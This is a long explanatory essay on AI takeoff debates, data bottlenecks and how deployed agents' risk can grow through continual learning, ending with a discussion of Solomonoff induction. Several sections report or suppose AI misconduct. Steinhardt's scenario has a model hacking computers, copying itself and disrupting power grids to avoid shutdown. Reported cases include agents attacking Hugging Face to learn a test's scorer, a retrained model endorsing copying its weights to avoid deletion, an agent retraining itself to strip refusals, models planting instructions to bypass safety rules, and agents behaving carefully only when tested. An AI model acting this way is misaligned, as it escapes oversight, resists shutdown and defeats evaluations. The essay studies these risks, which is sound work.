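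Yudkowsky pointed out that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which might mean that some brains have a better general design. Hanson answered that the same pattern could come from a shared resource in brain chemistry or from clever people having children with each other. Yudkowsky also cited the invention of science, which sped up progress in many fields at once. Hanson argued that this required enough people to be in contact with one another but no change to their brains.

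Hanson's most useful example, from *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), is Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. If a head start in self-improving tools were enough to take over the world, the team seemed well placed to do it. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users.

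Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's tools didn't help enough with the work of improving them. A reader of Hanson's summary raised a better objection, which accepts that each insight is small. If the first AI to beat the best human researcher produces 10 or 100 times as many insights a week, its owner could collect thousands of small ones before anyone else does. Hanson would have to argue that some of those insights only come from having many different users.

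### Who predicted language models?

Language models have a fairly simple architecture, which Karpathy implemented in 200 lines of code, and an enormous amount of learned content. Both sides of the debate have cited them as evidence. Yudkowsky has said that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued such systems would.

In 2023 a blogger went through the 700-page debate and scored its predictions by whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years. Yudkowsky won easily on Cyc. Hanson won on computing power, because Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Hanson had also expected AI projects to settle on similar architectures and share their improvements, and most of them did, using a network structure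 called the transformer. The blogger gave Hanson a slight lead overall and found no clear statement in the debate of the prediction Yudkowsky later took credit for.

The hardest item to score was whether AI needs human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the best Go player in the world without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of human skill weren't worth much. Hanson said his view had always allowed for narrow tools that don't need human knowledge. The blogger added that later programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2, which are messier games than Go, needed human data to get started. That is true of the StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota program learned by playing itself, with rewards that people had designed. GPT-4 is better evidence for Hanson, since its developers trained it on a large share of what people have written.

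Commenters disputed much of this. One compared giving researchers in 2008 a shipment of modern chips with giving them the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and thought the paper alone would have got them pretty far on the hardware they had. Another noted that laboratories mostly train each new model from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Another complaint was that if people can't agree afterward on how accurate the predictions were, the predictions were too vague.

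Hanson thought that content would matter most and that people would have to assemble it bit by bit. Yudkowsky thought that a simple, general design would work without much hardware or human knowledge. Hanson was closer on where a model's ability comes from, but Yudkowsky was closer on how simple a system could be and still absorb the content. So even if content is the bottleneck, progress needn't be slow, because a training run can take in content within months once it exists as text.

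Hanson's "content" also includes whatever is in a model's weights at release, and monitoring what an agent reads won't detect that. Such monitoring matters more if important knowledge is missing from existing text and AI systems have to gather it themselves.

### Most skills need practice

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks this is true of most skills. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. He argues that an AI that improves itself inside a data centre will get better at tests but only appear to get better at what the tests are supposed to measure.

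Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI abilities are very uneven, and he thinks this mostly reflects what the models had a chance to practise. Mechanize, a company that builds simulated tasks for training models, describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix a single observed failure. If training on one task carried over well to others, Reed says, AI companies should have shown it by now.

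Data on how things are done in practice is often missing altogether. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to get AI as far as it has got with programming. Programming is unusual because the text online is the work itself. For most jobs the text only describes the work or gives advice about it, so training on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary without any games. Better sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data, and Reed points out that there is no public archive of how people close investment rounds or win knife fights.

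Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at something it has no access to. On SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed also borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek that even a very clever simulator couldn't work out what customers will pay for a new product, because that fact doesn't exist until they have the chance to buy it. He describes a similar problem in Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, where he plans his strategy for weeks and the plan is useless about five minutes into the game.

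Reed doubts that the automated researchers could skip all this by inventing an AI that learns very well on the job, because they would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning algorithm was best.

Reed extends the argument to AI research itself in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026). Running a huge computing cluster or choosing a good experiment takes experience that is mostly in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed expects that developers would need months of footage to begin, that the first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail, and that such problems would add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, already has a related problem because some tasks require experts in attacking AI systems, and there are few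 good ones to hire.

Reed would like to be right, since a slower path would be good news, and he tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

### Forethought's answer

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the same obstacles and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Forethought, a research organisation, separates three ways in which data can fall short. A developer may need more of the same kind (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality), or examples of skills that its data doesn't contain at all (coverage). It also divides future progress into three phases. AI first comes to match people at AI research. It then improves AI software faster and faster on roughly the same hardware, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Finally, it learns the many jobs in the wider economy. These are the problems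 that Forethought expects in the first two phases:

| | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching people at AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger training runs | Already reduces the gains from larger training runs | May require separate data for many research skills |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve beyond the level of human experts | Little human writing about newly invented techniques |

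Forethought agrees with Reed that an AI needs data about a job to learn it. But today's models train on 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever processes, and a system that learned as efficiently as people would need only as much data as a human apprentice. Forethought expects automated researchers to invent such a system. This makes design the limit again, and the argument is much like Byrnes's, except that AI invents the new design.

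On simulation, Forethought replies that learning algorithms carry over to new subjects much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. The transformer began with language and now handles images and robot control. Researchers could develop a learning algorithm on programming and mathematics, then test how well it learns accounting software or World of Warcraft.

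This answers much, but not all, of Reed's point about continual learning, because those problems are varied and the researchers can measure progress on them. Digital tasks can mostly be retried quickly and cheaply, and an algorithm that does well on all of them could still struggle where each attempt takes six months. Forethought also admits that nobody is sure how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved, and that much of the apparent progress may have come from better data, as Reed says.

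On missing data, Forethought proposes cameras too. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, that would give

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years of experience per occupation.

Reed imagines almost the same exercise at TSMC but expects it to take years. This is because Reed imagines developers struggling to get anything out of messy recordings with methods like today's, while Forethought imagines an algorithm that learns from such recordings as well as people do.

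Companies might also refuse to hand over their data. Forethought gives the example of three firms that share the sandwich industry's profits of $3 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, and the third takes $4 because everyone now needs it. An equal share of the $9 would be $3, so each firm does better by holding out if the other two sell. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. It thinks exclusive deals, in which a company's data trains an AI that only that company can use, would overcome most refusals. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

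### Would the explosion still accelerate?

Forethought expects two slowdowns during the intelligence explosion. Developers can now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations, but that will stop working once AI is better than the experts. The other slowdown will come from AI's own inventions. Models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it, and a few papers by the AI won't be enough for a system that needs many examples. Lenat and Feigenbaum described the same limit in 1987, the point where no one is left to tell the program the next fact.

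Forethought argues that these problems lengthen each step by about the same proportion, so progress still speeds up. Suppose one step would take 4 months without data problems and the next would take 1 month. If both take 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months.

The conclusion depends on data problems lengthening each step by roughly the same proportion. For the second step to take as long as the first, data problems would have to multiply its length by 6 instead of 1.5, which seems unlikely. But if the steps would otherwise have taken 4 months and 3 months, multiplying the second by 2 would be enough, since both would then take 6 months. Forethought's argument is therefore much safer if the explosion would have been very fast without data problems.

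Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion. It estimates that at the start, AI and human researchers together might supply ten times as much research labour as before. If labour accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the other half, software improves about three times as fast (√10). The overall pace of AI progress perhaps doubles.

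Forethought doesn't claim that an explosion is certain. Data might significantly delay the first phase, and some software improvements may only work with ever larger training runs, so a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration. One reader suggested that good research judgement at a moving frontier requires learning from few examples, so progress might not accelerate until AI can learn from about as few examples as people do.

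Reed's claims about practice and missing data describe current systems well, but his claim about sample efficiency is weaker. A new employee also starts without an archive of past examples of the job, and learns by watching and trying. An efficient AI could do the same if it had access to the work. Forethought does not refute Reed's point about access, since even in its fastest scenario AI must collect real-world data before it can do most jobs.

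### The threat that follows

If Reed is right, AI becomes dangerous gradually, because developers have to put systems to work, see where they fail and train the next ones on what happened. He thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do in private. Organisations with detailed records of real work would have more power than they realise, and AI companies might take over industries one at a time to get experience of that work.

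This involves many more actors than Byrnes's small group with ten chips. Hanson argued in 2008 that the leader's advantage shrinks when competitors can learn about each other's work, share standards and depend on one another for supplies. He thought information leaks were the main reason farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions. An AI company that needs thousands of customers will struggle to keep its progress secret, and its customers will see many of the failures.

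But with more actors, more people could misuse the systems, and exclusive data deals would hide much of the learning from outsiders. Gradual change could still be fairly quick. *Transformer* concludes that the two sides disagree mostly about timing, with one expecting the world to start changing within months of AI automating its own research and the other expecting it to take perhaps five years, or twenty.

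The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Reed makes an exception for programming, where AI companies are their own customers and have plenty of data. Hacking has a lot in common with programming. A developer can copy widely used software into a data centre, let an AI attack it any number of times, and have a computer check whether each attack worked. The AI would still need to learn the layout of a particular target, but it could get most of its practice without outsiders noticing. Reed's argument fits laboratory work better, because someone has to carry out the experiments and wait for the results.

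## The case that danger grows as a deployed agent learns

Reed expects developers to deploy a system, see where it fails and train the next one on what happened. On a third view, the danger can arise before the next system is trained. An agent may be acceptable when it is released and dangerous a year later because of what it has learned since. If so, its design and first evaluation aren't enough to show whether it is safe.

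Learning can raise both the chance that an agent attempts something harmful and the chance that it succeeds. Take the strong model from the table of invented numbers, which succeeds 15% of the time without the key information and 80% of the time with it. Suppose that it makes an attempt once in 10,000 jobs at release, and once in 1,000 after a year of learning. Over a million jobs, the number of successful attempts goes from

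1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.15 = 15

to

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.80 = 800.

Better information alone would have raised it to 80, and more frequent attempts alone to 150. A perfect test at release would have found only the 15.

### From collecting facts to collecting computers

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote a scenario in 2023 that starts with a harmless request. The model in it, a successor to GPT-4 from around 2030, is better than people at hacking and persuasion and about as good as them at planning.

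1. The developer trains the model to look for information that would help with a task, but only when a user's request calls for it. The training leaves the model with a general tendency to seek new information.
2. A curious user asks it to collect everything it can find about physics. It stops after five or ten facts. The user keeps pushing until it searches in a loop, then leaves it running for weeks.
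3. Language models tend to continue the pattern of the text in front of them, and that text is now a long record of the model collecting information. The tendency becomes stronger than the safety training.
4. More computers would speed up the search, so the model hacks into smaller data centres or home machines and runs thousands of copies of itself. It also hacks into surveillance cameras and messaging servers to get at what they hold.
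5. It works out that people will eventually notice and shut it down. To stop them, it disrupts power grids, communications and defence systems.

Nobody needs to retrain the model. An evaluator who examined the weights in the final week could find them unchanged since release.

Steinhardt wrote four such scenarios. Assuming a model this capable, he gave a 3% to 20% probability for each that something like it is possible. He found this one less plausible than the scenarios about cut-throat business competition and a cyberattack that spreads beyond its target. Engineers he consulted thought that spreading a large model across hacked home computers would make it about 1,000 times less efficient, but they found the data-centre version more believable.

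The early steps are now ordinary, since companies train models to search and users leave agents working for long periods. Something like the hacking has happened too. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that in July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking exercise joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By Greenblatt's account, they most often did so to learn how the exercise's scorer worked, and sometimes to get credentials or shared infrastructure.

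Agents have sought information, and then access that would get them more of it. But these agents were trying to pass a test, which is closer to cheating than to an uncontrolled drive to gather information. The evidence that a long loop of harmless searches can override safety training is much weaker. *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks using and attacking live agents, recorded uncontrolled use of resources, but a badly written loop can cause that without any change in the agent's aims.

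Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, reports that AI agents have already broken into other systems and broken out of containment. He classes full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps close.

### New beliefs, same goals

Steinhardt's model changes because of a pattern in its recent text. An agent could also change because it forms a new belief and remembers it, as Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*.

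Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, first argues that agents will get lasting memory because employers will want it. He compares an agent without such memory to a person with severe amnesia, who can do simple office work from written instructions but never picks up the subtleties of the job. A supervisor would have to remind that person every day to watch for two fields that people often swap, while an ordinary employee could be told once.

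What an agent believes affects what its goals lead it to do. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring more about animals than before. Similarly, an agent with the goal of being helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some AIs are people. The wording of its goal would stay the same, but it would now have a reason to protect other AIs from its users. Herd thinks it would be hard to block memories like this while keeping useful ones, such as which folder the reports go in.

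In 2025 Herd had only anecdotes he hadn't checked, such as chatbots announcing that they were conscious and wanted to survive. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a 2026 experiment, tests almost exactly his example. The experimenter trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on about 7,000 invented documents in which a prestigious research group reports in 2027 that certain advanced language models count as moral persons.

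The model mostly accepted this, and in some settings its behaviour changed a great deal. When asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user's bitcoin wallet as compensation for unpaid work, the original model almost never sided with the AI, while the retrained one did in 38% of answers. In a longer interview about AI welfare, the retrained model called itself a moral person, although the invented report covered only 11 other models. It also endorsed secretly copying its own weights to another server to avoid deletion, though it said disabling a shutdown would be wrong.

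In five workplace scenarios, including one in which the model learned it was about to be replaced, the retrained model behaved much like the original. The new belief seemed to affect its behavior only after a cue, such as a mention of the year 2027. The test covered one fairly small model, with about five runs per scenario, so the lack of an effect is only mildly reassuring.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* found the opposite problem, in which a model applies a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. The two results are compatible, because a new belief can fail to affect the situations it is relevant to and still turn up where nobody expects it. Both problems make the belief's effect on behavior hard to predict.

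### How goals could change on the job

The 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* covers goals as well as beliefs. Its post on safety, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways a deployed agent's goals might change.

One reason a deployed agent could become more dangerous as it learns is that nobody has selected the experience it learns from. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but once deployed, the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. Similarly, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation.

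The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives a more detailed example. CodeBot, a hypothetical programming assistant, updates its weights based on users' reactions. Sometimes it refuses a request, and the user objects that they are a security professional. Usually this is true, and the user is happier if CodeBot then complies. Over thousands of conversations it learns to refuse less often, although nobody has attacked it or meant to change it.

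An agent may even start the retraining itself. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, researchers asked a coding agent to fix an application that was giving users wrong answers. The application and the agent ran on the same model. Without being told to, the agent retrained and replaced that model, which changed the application and all future copies of the agent. Irregular also showed that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned earlier. The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the result, which few agents have. It was less likely to choose retraining when the researchers provided a clear way to fix the application itself.

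Reflection may also change an agent's values. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it can't be both, and may settle the conflict by ranking one above the other. It may even come to see its various values as examples of one simpler value, as some people start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians. The result could be an improvement, such as more concern for animals, or something most people would find appalling. An agent with lasting memory can keep such conclusions.

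This is the most speculative of the three routes, and the post acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view of reflection. An agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The post replies that planning involves questioning subgoals, so the agent will already have the habit of questioning goals. It adds that some developers encourage reflection on deeper values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, expresses the hope that Claude will come to endorse its values after careful thought.

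The last route is the spread of values between copies that share a memory bank. Alex Mallen gave the main argument for it in May 2025, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. Unlike most values, a desire for long-term influence gives an agent a particular reason to care whether later copies share it, because those that do can help. If one copy in many thousands develops this desire, it has a motive to write something persuasive into the shared memory, and the copies that read it may do the same.

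The desire would spread or die out the way a skill does when people pass it on. If each copy that has the desire passes it to an average of 1.1 later copies, one case becomes about 117 after fifty rounds. An evaluator who tested only the first few hundred copies would probably not detect it.

Mallen called the idea speculative and knew of no clear examples, but there is now a partial one. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that some models in training had put unauthorised instructions into the summaries that let a long task continue past the limit of the context window. OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling attempts to bypass safety rules in one training run, and at least one false instruction changed what happened later. These instructions passed between contexts within a single task, not through a memory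 that thousands of copies share. They show that models sometimes write such instructions and that later contexts can act on them, but not that a lasting desire for influence spreads this way.

The three routes could also combine. An agent might pick up a bad habit in one kind of job, turn it into a general aim by reflecting on it, and then pass that aim on.

### Why an evaluation expires

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, then test it and freeze the weights. Whatever the model picked up earlier, safety training comes afterwards and can correct it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. An agent that learns at work loses it, because the job becomes one more stage of training, and that stage rewards doing the job well. (The same loss affects attempts to keep hazardous material out of the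 original training data, since the agent may come across it later.)

Safety training has no special protection, because the same weights store an agent's rules of conduct and everything else it has learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. An agent could therefore lose some of its caution as it learns.

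A test result can become out of date as an agent learns. For example, a government institute might test CodeBot in January and find that it knows little about exploiting software flaws. By July, CodeBot could have learned a good deal about them from security researchers who were discussing them legitimately. It might also have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and to be careful only when answering those. Monthly testing would help, but it costs more, and an agent that learns from every interaction may learn from the tests too.

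The Oxford argument applies only to changes in the weights, which are much harder to correct than notes or retrieved documents. The distinction matters less for testing, though. In the experiment on moral personhood, a summary of the invented report in the model's context made it side with the AI more often than retraining did. If a paragraph can do that, a year of notes in a memory bank could make an evaluation out of date even if the weights stay the same.

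Testers could evaluate the agent with a large artificial memory bank, but months of realistic memories are hard to fake in advance. Mallen points out that the memories in a real bank depend on each other. The agent kept some notes because of what earlier notes had led it to do.

In January 2026 the Oxford group thought that continual learning in the most advanced models was quite far away. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise describes current language models as largely static, because updating them makes them forget. Irregular's experiment suggests that some deployed weights could start changing sooner than the Oxford group expected, without any company choosing to sell a model that learns continually.

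### Forty years of experience a day

How quickly an evaluation goes out of date depends on how much the system learns, and copies can learn from each other. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent for eight hours a day and gives each copy what all the others have learned. Together they gain

10,000 × 8 = 80,000 hours a day.

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this is 40 working years, or most of a career, every day.

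In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) gets a much larger number from the same idea, which he credits to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A million copies learning around the clock would gain roughly 2,500 years of learning a day. A central server could average the changes that each copy's experience makes to its weights and send the result to every copy. Steinhardt expects this to lose little efficiency, since developers already train models on batches of millions of words.

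Forty years of experience a day is an upper limit, and the real figure is probably far lower because much of the experience is repetitive. If all 10,000 copies handle returns from the same supplier, they learn very little from the last few thousand. Even for something simple, like estimating how often the supplier rejects a return, 10,000 independent cases reduce the random error only by a factor of 100 (√10,000) compared with a single case.

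The copies also gain their experience in parallel. An employee with 40 years of experience could use the first year's lessons in the second, but the copies all start the day with the same knowledge and can't build on each other's lessons until they share them. Pooling their experience also doesn't solve the problem of slow experiments that Lenat and Feigenbaum raised. And in a lot of work, nobody tells the agent whether it did well.

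Language models have already had a chance to benefit from this kind of experience, with disappointing results. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* observes that they collectively build up research experience much faster than any person, but have not become as good at carrying out a whole research project as capable people do after years of practice. This is better evidence than the arithmetic, though it may only show that today's agents are bad at learning from their experience, which could change.

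Pooling is most useful for rare events. Something that happens once in 10,000 working days happens to a person about once in a 40-year career, but among the 10,000 copies it happens about once a day. This is useful if the event is an unusual kind of fraud, but risky if it is an agent stumbling on a way around one of its own restrictions, because one copy's discovery can reach all the others by the next morning.

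### Limits, resets and better habits

A developer can require an agent to stay close to the version that passed the tests, and test it again if it changes too much. But "close" is hard to define, because one line in the agent's memory bank, such as the belief that some AIs are people, may matter more than thousands of lines about software.

Limits on learning can also block useful updates. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a paper about robots that keep learning, points out that a checking system that rejects every update will have a perfect safety record, but the robot will learn nothing. It argues that developers should count the useful updates they reject as well as the harmful ones they let through. If strict limits make agents much worse at their jobs, companies will be tempted to loosen them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely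 that companies will offer the public agents whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable. But it expects open-source developers to release agents without limits on their updates, which could put pressure on the companies.

Notes are easier to deal with than weights because people can read and delete them. Mallen adds that the developer still has the original version, which passed its tests, and can go back to it at any time. The developer can also clear the memory periodically, or give different groups of copies separate memories so that a bad idea can't reach all of them. So the spread in his scenario depends on a choice that developers can reverse. But resets also throw away useful lessons, and a note can influence later copies without looking suspicious to a person.

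Learning can also make an agent behave better. New employees make mistakes that experienced ones have learned to avoid, and an agent that handles an unfamiliar situation badly could be corrected the same day instead of in the next release. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) applies this idea to the safeguards around an agent, which adapt using a growing record of past episodes. An honest agent that remembers what it did last month can also give a fuller account of it.

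An agent's conduct may not improve as fast as its skill. It gets an error message when its code doesn't run, but when it misleads a customer, it gets a correction only if someone finds out. Until then, the customer may give it a good rating.

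## How much can be inferred from little evidence

Withholding information only works against an agent that can't infer the missing facts. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that people badly underestimate how much a clever enough reasoner could infer.

In the story, the average person would score 140 on today's IQ tests. One night, stars across the sky start changing brightness, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes can be read as ones and zeros, and they stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. People work out that the message is probably a picture, and spend ten years analysing it before the next one arrives. The second picture shows that some objects have moved, and the third shows how their motion is changing. By then physicists have a decent theory of how things move in a world with five dimensions,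 and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

The senders turn out to be slow aliens running the human world as a simulation. The humans, who stand for the AI, trick them into granting internet access and take over. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

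Detecting acceleration takes at least three frames, because two give only an average speed. Suppose the frames are a tenth of a second apart and the apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres. It falls 4.9 centimetres in the first interval and 14.7 in the second, so it is speeding up.

### Counting evidence in bits

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a reasoner's confidence. For two rival hypotheses it is

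odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a manager thinks a printer is three times as likely to be out of toner as broken. A warning light comes on 80% of the time when the toner has run out and 10% of the time when the printer is broken, so the likelihood ratio is 8. If the light is on, the odds go from 3:1 to 24:1. If the light were equally common in both cases, the ratio would be 1, and the manager would learn nothing from it, no matter how long they thought about it.

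Evidence that doubles the odds of a hypothesis provides one bit. Singling out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits, which is 10 for 1,024 hypotheses, about 20 for a million and about 30 for a billion. Yudkowsky accepts the corresponding limit that one more bit of data can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

A reasoner that halves the remaining hypotheses with each observation needs 30 observations to narrow a billion down to one. One that eliminates a quarter of them each time needs about 72, and one that eliminates 1% needs about 2,060. Yudkowsky thinks humans are far from the ideal, with plenty of room for improvement.

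The first three pictures in the story contain 12.6 million bits, far more than the 500 or so that Yudkowsky guesses the laws of physics might take to write down in *Complexity and Intelligence*, also from 2008. But most of the bits in a picture repeat each other or have nothing to do with the question. A computational physicist who criticised the falling-apple claim in 2023 pointed out that in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records little more than a Game Boy camera.

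### The ideal predictor

Hypotheses usually aren't equally likely, so a reasoner also needs a prior. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) describes a family of theorems showing that no learning algorithm does better than any other when results are averaged evenly over all possible problems. For example, if every endless sequence of ones and zeros is equally likely, then after a thousand ones in a row, half of the sequences that still fit continue with a zero, so a reasoner with no preference among them can't learn anything from the past about what comes next.

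The American AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that the reasoner should favour simple explanations. Solomonoff induction works roughly like this:

1. List every computer program that could be generating the observations.
2. Give each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length.
3. Drop the programs that disagree with what has happened so far.
4. Let the rest vote on what comes next, in proportion to their weights.

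The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. One short line of code prints the 9s, but a program for the random number has to contain all the digits, which take about 3,300 bits.

Solomonoff proved a limit on how wrong this predictor can be in total. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reviews this result and several related ones. In a simple form, it is

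E[d₁] + E[d₂] + E[d₃] + … ≤ K(μ) × ln 2.

Here μ is the true process behind the observations, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. dₜ is the squared gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones at step t. E is the average over everything μ might produce, and ln 2 is about 0.69. If K(μ) is 500 bits, the expected squared gaps add up to at most about 347, even over an infinite sequence, so they must shrink toward zero.

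This supports Yudkowsky's general point well, since a simple world can't surprise an ideal reasoner for long. It supports the claim about the apple less well, because the limit applies to the total and doesn't guarantee anything about the third frame. Also, μ has to generate what this particular camera records, which takes much more than the laws of physics. Yudkowsky notes that a short program could print the whole universe, but printing only the Earth would take a far longer one, because it would have to specify where the Earth is, which he compares to giving directions to a single grain of sand.

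Hutter gives an example that separates the two kinds of information. Someone shows the predictor the same picture over and over, and the picture takes a million bits to describe. The formula above allows hundreds of thousands of errors, because the predictor can't guess what is in the picture. Once it has seen the picture, a different formula allows only a handful more errors, because it can guess almost immediately that the same picture will keep repeating.

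The choice of programming language also affects K. Switching between two ordinary languages changes K by at most the length of a translator between them. That difference hardly matters with a lot of data, but it could matter a lot with three frames, because a translator of a few thousand bits is several times longer than Yudkowsky's 500-bit physics.

### Why nobody can build it

Computers can only approximate Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever without producing the next symbol and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

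*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyzes how much an approximation can lose. If a predictor's total score, averaged over all the worlds that Solomonoff's method considers, is at most η bits worse than the ideal, its average extra error is also on the order of η. But in a particular world that takes K bits to describe, the extra error can be on the order of η × 2ᴷ. If η is 0.001 and K is 30, that is about a million, while the ideal predictor's total error would be at most about 21.

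That is a worst case. Li and Teng prove it by constructing a predictor that starts guessing at random after a particular rare opening. A real system needn't do this, but the proof means that a system can be almost perfect on average and still do very badly in an unusual situation.

### Legg's theorem and the simple core

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no predictor that a computer can run is both short and universal. A predictor that can learn every sequence with complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited data, time and memory.

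If a predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, its own complexity can't be much below n. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess, so the predictor gets every symbol wrong. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip the answer. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself.

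Legg's theorem is about learning *all* sequences up to some complexity. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences of any complexity, such as a long random string that repeats. So although the theorem seems bad for Byrnes's "simple(ish) core of intelligence", it doesn't prove what one commenter used it to argue to Byrnes, that an agent can only predict complex things by being just as complex.

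Legg also found that the troublesome sequences are extremely hard to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. For the hundredth symbol, this limit is about 10³⁰ steps. Any sequence a real computer could keep generating at a reasonable speed is well within the limit.

So a short program can be an extremely general learner. But Legg's version makes its hundredth prediction by running each program of up to 100 bits for more than 10³⁰ steps. The mathematics is therefore consistent with Byrnes's simple core, but gives no reason to expect that it would run on a gaming graphics card.

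In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky addresses a similar argument, that a sealed-off AI can't improve itself because its complexity can't grow. He says the theorems behind it limit what a system of a given complexity can do, but most systems are far below that limit. Adding complexity doesn't necessarily help either, since taking in random bits would also make a mind more complex.

### The case against the falling apple

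The computational physicist interpreted Yudkowsky as saying that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the AI's list, and that an apple and a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but a webcam can't show this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other so weakly that each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance that he shielded from draughts to measure the pull between objects in a laboratory.

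In a video, two apples fall side by side without approaching each other. To explain this with Newton's law of gravity, the AI has to suppose that something out of shot is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. Other explanations need nothing so large. For example, the ground might attract everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship.

Einstein arrived at general relativity partly by noticing that someone in a closed box can't tell steady acceleration from gravity. The spaceship footage might therefore give a very good physicist the idea for the theory, but it can't confirm the theory.

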